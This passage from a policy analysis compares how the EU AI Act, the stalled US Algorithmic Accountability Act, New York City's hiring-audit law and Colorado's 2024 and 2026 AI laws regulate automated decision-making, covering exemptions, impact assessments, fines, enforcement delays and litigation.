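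Mökander and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the seasonal worker has no reason to care which technique produced the refusal. There is a case for the narrower term, since people can read and challenge a fixed rule in a way they cannot with a neural network, and a law that covered every spreadsheet would be expensive to enforce. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, whatever the technique, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. But this protection is weaker when an official takes a real part in the decision.

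### Moves towards decisions and their effects

The adopted Act kept the term but gives more weight than the proposal did to the decisions people make with AI. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This can apply in four situations: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

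A program that sorts loan applications by document type could qualify for the exemption. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out the lender's score. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but must record its reasons before selling the system and register it in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register. The EU test resembles the US bill's test of whether a result serves as a basis for a decision, but the EU threshold is higher.

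The adopted Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the current wording of *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this before first using a system with a listed use, except in critical infrastructure. So must any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This includes the online lender, but usually not a private company that uses AI to choose its staff.

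The lender would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the score, and how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The lender must update this information when circumstances change and notify the market surveillance authority. Article 27 is much closer to the US impact assessment than anything in the 2021 proposal, and it is the best evidence that EU law moved in the direction Mökander and colleagues wanted. It still requires less than the US bill. The lender doesn't have to describe its old process, measure whether the system performs differently for different groups, or consult anyone. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says only that deployers "could involve" affected groups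 and independent experts. The US bill goes further by requiring consultation "to the extent possible", wording that Mökander and colleagues found too loose.

Under Article 86, a person who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. The US bill gave rejected applicants no comparable right.

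### Fines and the delay

The 2021 proposal would have allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and poor data quality, and up to €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, according to JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*. The adopted Act raised the top figure and lowered the next:

| Breach of the adopted EU Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
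| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Since 2026 the lower amount also applies to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. For a lender with 300 staff and €80 million in turnover, this cuts the maximum fine for an ordinary breach from €15 million to €2.4 million.

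Article 27, which requires fundamental rights impact assessments, is not on the list of duties that carry the 3% fine, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends mainly on national law. The Act also covers public authorities, but each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own.

Most of these duties have yet to apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. Two years after the EU Act became law, providers still lacked much of the detail they needed, although Mökander and colleagues had contrasted the detail of the EU text with the vagueness of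 the US bill.

Sources give different dates for the amendment because it went through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

The new dates also determine which systems the rules will cover. If the software firm puts its score on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to the firm and its customers only once the design changes significantly. The firm can sell the unchanged score to new lenders after that date. Companies often retrain credit models on fresh data, so the reach of this exemption will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change. The exemption has no end date,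 but it does not extend to systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

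## What was passed in the United States instead: New York City and Colorado

In August 2022 Mökander and colleagues thought the US bill was unlikely to get any further. Bills resembling the EU's data protection and competition laws had already stalled in Congress, which had passed only two federal technology laws in 25 years. They cited polls in which support for more regulation of big technology companies fell from 56% of Americans in April 2021 to 44% in May 2022. Republicans objected to alleged bias against conservatives on social media, while Democrats objected to misinformation. The FTC's Democratic majority could still act without a new law, but Mökander and colleagues expected it to concentrate on competition and privacy.

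Mökander, Juneja, Watson and Floridi thought EU rules were more likely than American ones to spread abroad, through a "Brussels effect" with no equivalent "Washington effect". Companies that follow EU rules everywhere may also press their own governments to adopt similar ones, so that local competitors bear the same costs.

### Congress and the FTC

Mökander, Juneja, Watson and Floridi were right about Congress. The 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act died in committee, even though Democrats controlled both chambers. Its sponsors tried again in September 2023 with S. 2892 and H.R. 5628, which also died in committee.

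The sponsors introduced the current versions in 2025, S. 2164 in June and H.R. 5511 in September. U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists eight senators as sponsors of the Senate bill, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists 31 sponsors of the House bill. All are Democrats, and they are fewer than the ten senators and forty representatives who sponsored the 2022 versions. Neither bill had left committee by the end of August 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

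The 2025 Senate bill would still make the FTC require assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes". The stated purpose of the 2025 House bill is to require assessments of "certain algorithms".

The forecast about the FTC was also close. On 11 August 2022, a week before the commentary appeared, the FTC asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, including questions about algorithmic error and discrimination. It issued no rule, but it did bring individual cases. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A case like this can stop one company's harmful practice, but it does not require other companies to assess their systems.

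### A fixed metric in New York City

New York City passed a narrower law before the sponsors introduced the 2022 bill. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

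Mökander and colleagues had worried that companies could define "performance" to suit themselves. The department's rules largely remove that choice by prescribing an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose whom to interview:

| | Applied | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
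| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 60 | 40% | 0.80 |

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The rules also partly address the worry that companies would stop collecting data on groups. An auditor who lacks enough historical data can use test data, and the summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown.

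New York City sets the metric so that employers can't choose a flattering one, but its metric can still miss harm because it doesn't account for where an employer sets the cut-off. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 18 of them could be men. The selection rate would then be 2% for women and 18% for men, a ratio of 0.11, but the published audit would show no difference.

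### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, which only the employer knows.

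In an early study, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that their tool had too little influence on employment decisions for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

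Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and so passed the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tools may have selected people from different groups at similar rates, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not cover it. Wright and colleagues think this discretion may explain the pattern.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, also points to real violations. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which job applicants are unlikely to make about a tool they haven't been told about. It received two in the law's first two years.

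Even a law with a precise metric is therefore weaker when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. One remedy is to require companies to record why they consider themselves exempt. The EU Act requires this of providers who say that a listed system is not high-risk, but New York's law has no such requirement.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado went much further with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It was the first broad state law on the use of AI in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Companies that developed or deployed high-risk AI systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments.

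Colorado's law used the European terms "high-risk" and "deployer", and its definition of an AI system, like the EU's, depended on inference. This was probably the closest any American state came to a Brussels effect in legislation. But a system was high-risk only if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The law therefore focused on decisions, as Mökander and colleagues preferred, though it kept the term "AI", which they wanted lawmakers to drop.

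The law never took effect. Polis had signed it with reservations and expected changes. Technology companies and business groups said it was vague and would burden small firms, while consumer and labour groups defended it. Lawmakers could not agree on a revision in 2025 and only postponed the start from February to June 2026. They replaced the law before the new date.

The other form of the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU standards voluntarily, has had little chance to appear for high-risk systems because the EU has postponed most of the duties that apply to them.

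### The replacement

Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad bipartisan support. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Colorado made the change in terminology that Mökander and colleagues had recommended to the EU, but also dropped the impact assessment.

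| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Required for most deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required for most deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that a company uses the technology | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
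| Explanation after an adverse decision | Reasons and the system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The law firm Davis Polk also lists impact assessments among the parts lawmakers left out. The new law requires developers to tell deployers about their product's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Both must keep records for three years. Neither has to measure differential performance or compare the technology with the process it replaces.

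The surviving duties are most useful against individual mistakes. If a lender refuses someone a loan because its records wrongly show an unpaid debt, the applicant can have the record corrected and ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. This standard is fuller than the one in the 2024 law. But if the software rejects reliable borrowers from one group twice as often as those from another, no single applicant can see the disparity, and no one is required to measure it.

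Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law divides fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, and voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own acts. A claimant would still have to find evidence of discrimination, which an impact assessment might have supplied.

The new law's scope includes much of what Mökander and colleagues wanted. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. A small lender and its small software supplier would both have duties, which closes the gap that worried Mökander and colleagues in the US bill. However, the law has large exemptions by sector. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the law does not apply to health providers and health plans, except when they hire staff.

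The definition also does not depend on inference, so it could cover a benefits program that only applies rules written by officials. The EU Act would almost certainly exclude such a program. Covered decisions include those about public benefits, but a deployer must be a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state benefits office. Lawmakers seem to have had some public bodies in mind, because the education provisions refer to school districts' complaint procedures.

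Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company that can correct a violation usually has 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The 2022 federal bill would have given the FTC 75 new staff.

### The draft rules

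The new law leaves important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed its first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. It issued a revised draft on 6 October.

Much of the argument concerns the words "materially influence". The statute requires the output to be more than a minor factor and to affect the outcome. The August draft offered two competing tests, and the employment law firm Fisher Phillips said the choice between them would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the October version presumes material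 influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan. The draft presumes that the score mattered. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer will often agree with an accurate score. The objection is fair, but only the lender has evidence of how the officer decided. Without a presumption, companies in Colorado could privately conclude that their tools aren't covered, as happened in New York. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, so they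 probably wouldn't cover the score here, because the officer reviewed the file.

Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility cut-off. That would leave out tools that a technology-neutral definition is meant to cover.

The draft rules would restore part of what the statute removed. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and a general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. There has been no comparable move to restore impact assessments.

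Business groups want more time to comply, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but argued, with two other advocacy groups, that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility.

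### The xAI lawsuit

A court order may matter more than the January date. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including First Amendment and Equal Protection claims. One of xAI's objections was that the law banned algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April.

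Three days later, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement under the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session, including the 2026 law. The ban covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to make that request. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI could file as late as 12 January, and the court would then need time to decide. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

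The 2026 law can therefore take effect on 1 January while nobody can enforce it. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, since the new law contains neither the duty of care nor the definition of algorithmic discrimination that the complaint attacked. The old law has also remained a political target. In July, two months after its repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still named it.

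### Federal agencies' own systems

The White House has set rules for some of the public decisions that the US bill left out. In April 2025 its budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 version and covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's access to a government service. Agencies must test such systems before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and give affected people a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum would cover a federal agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims, but not the county child-welfare tool in the commentary. A later administration could withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress.
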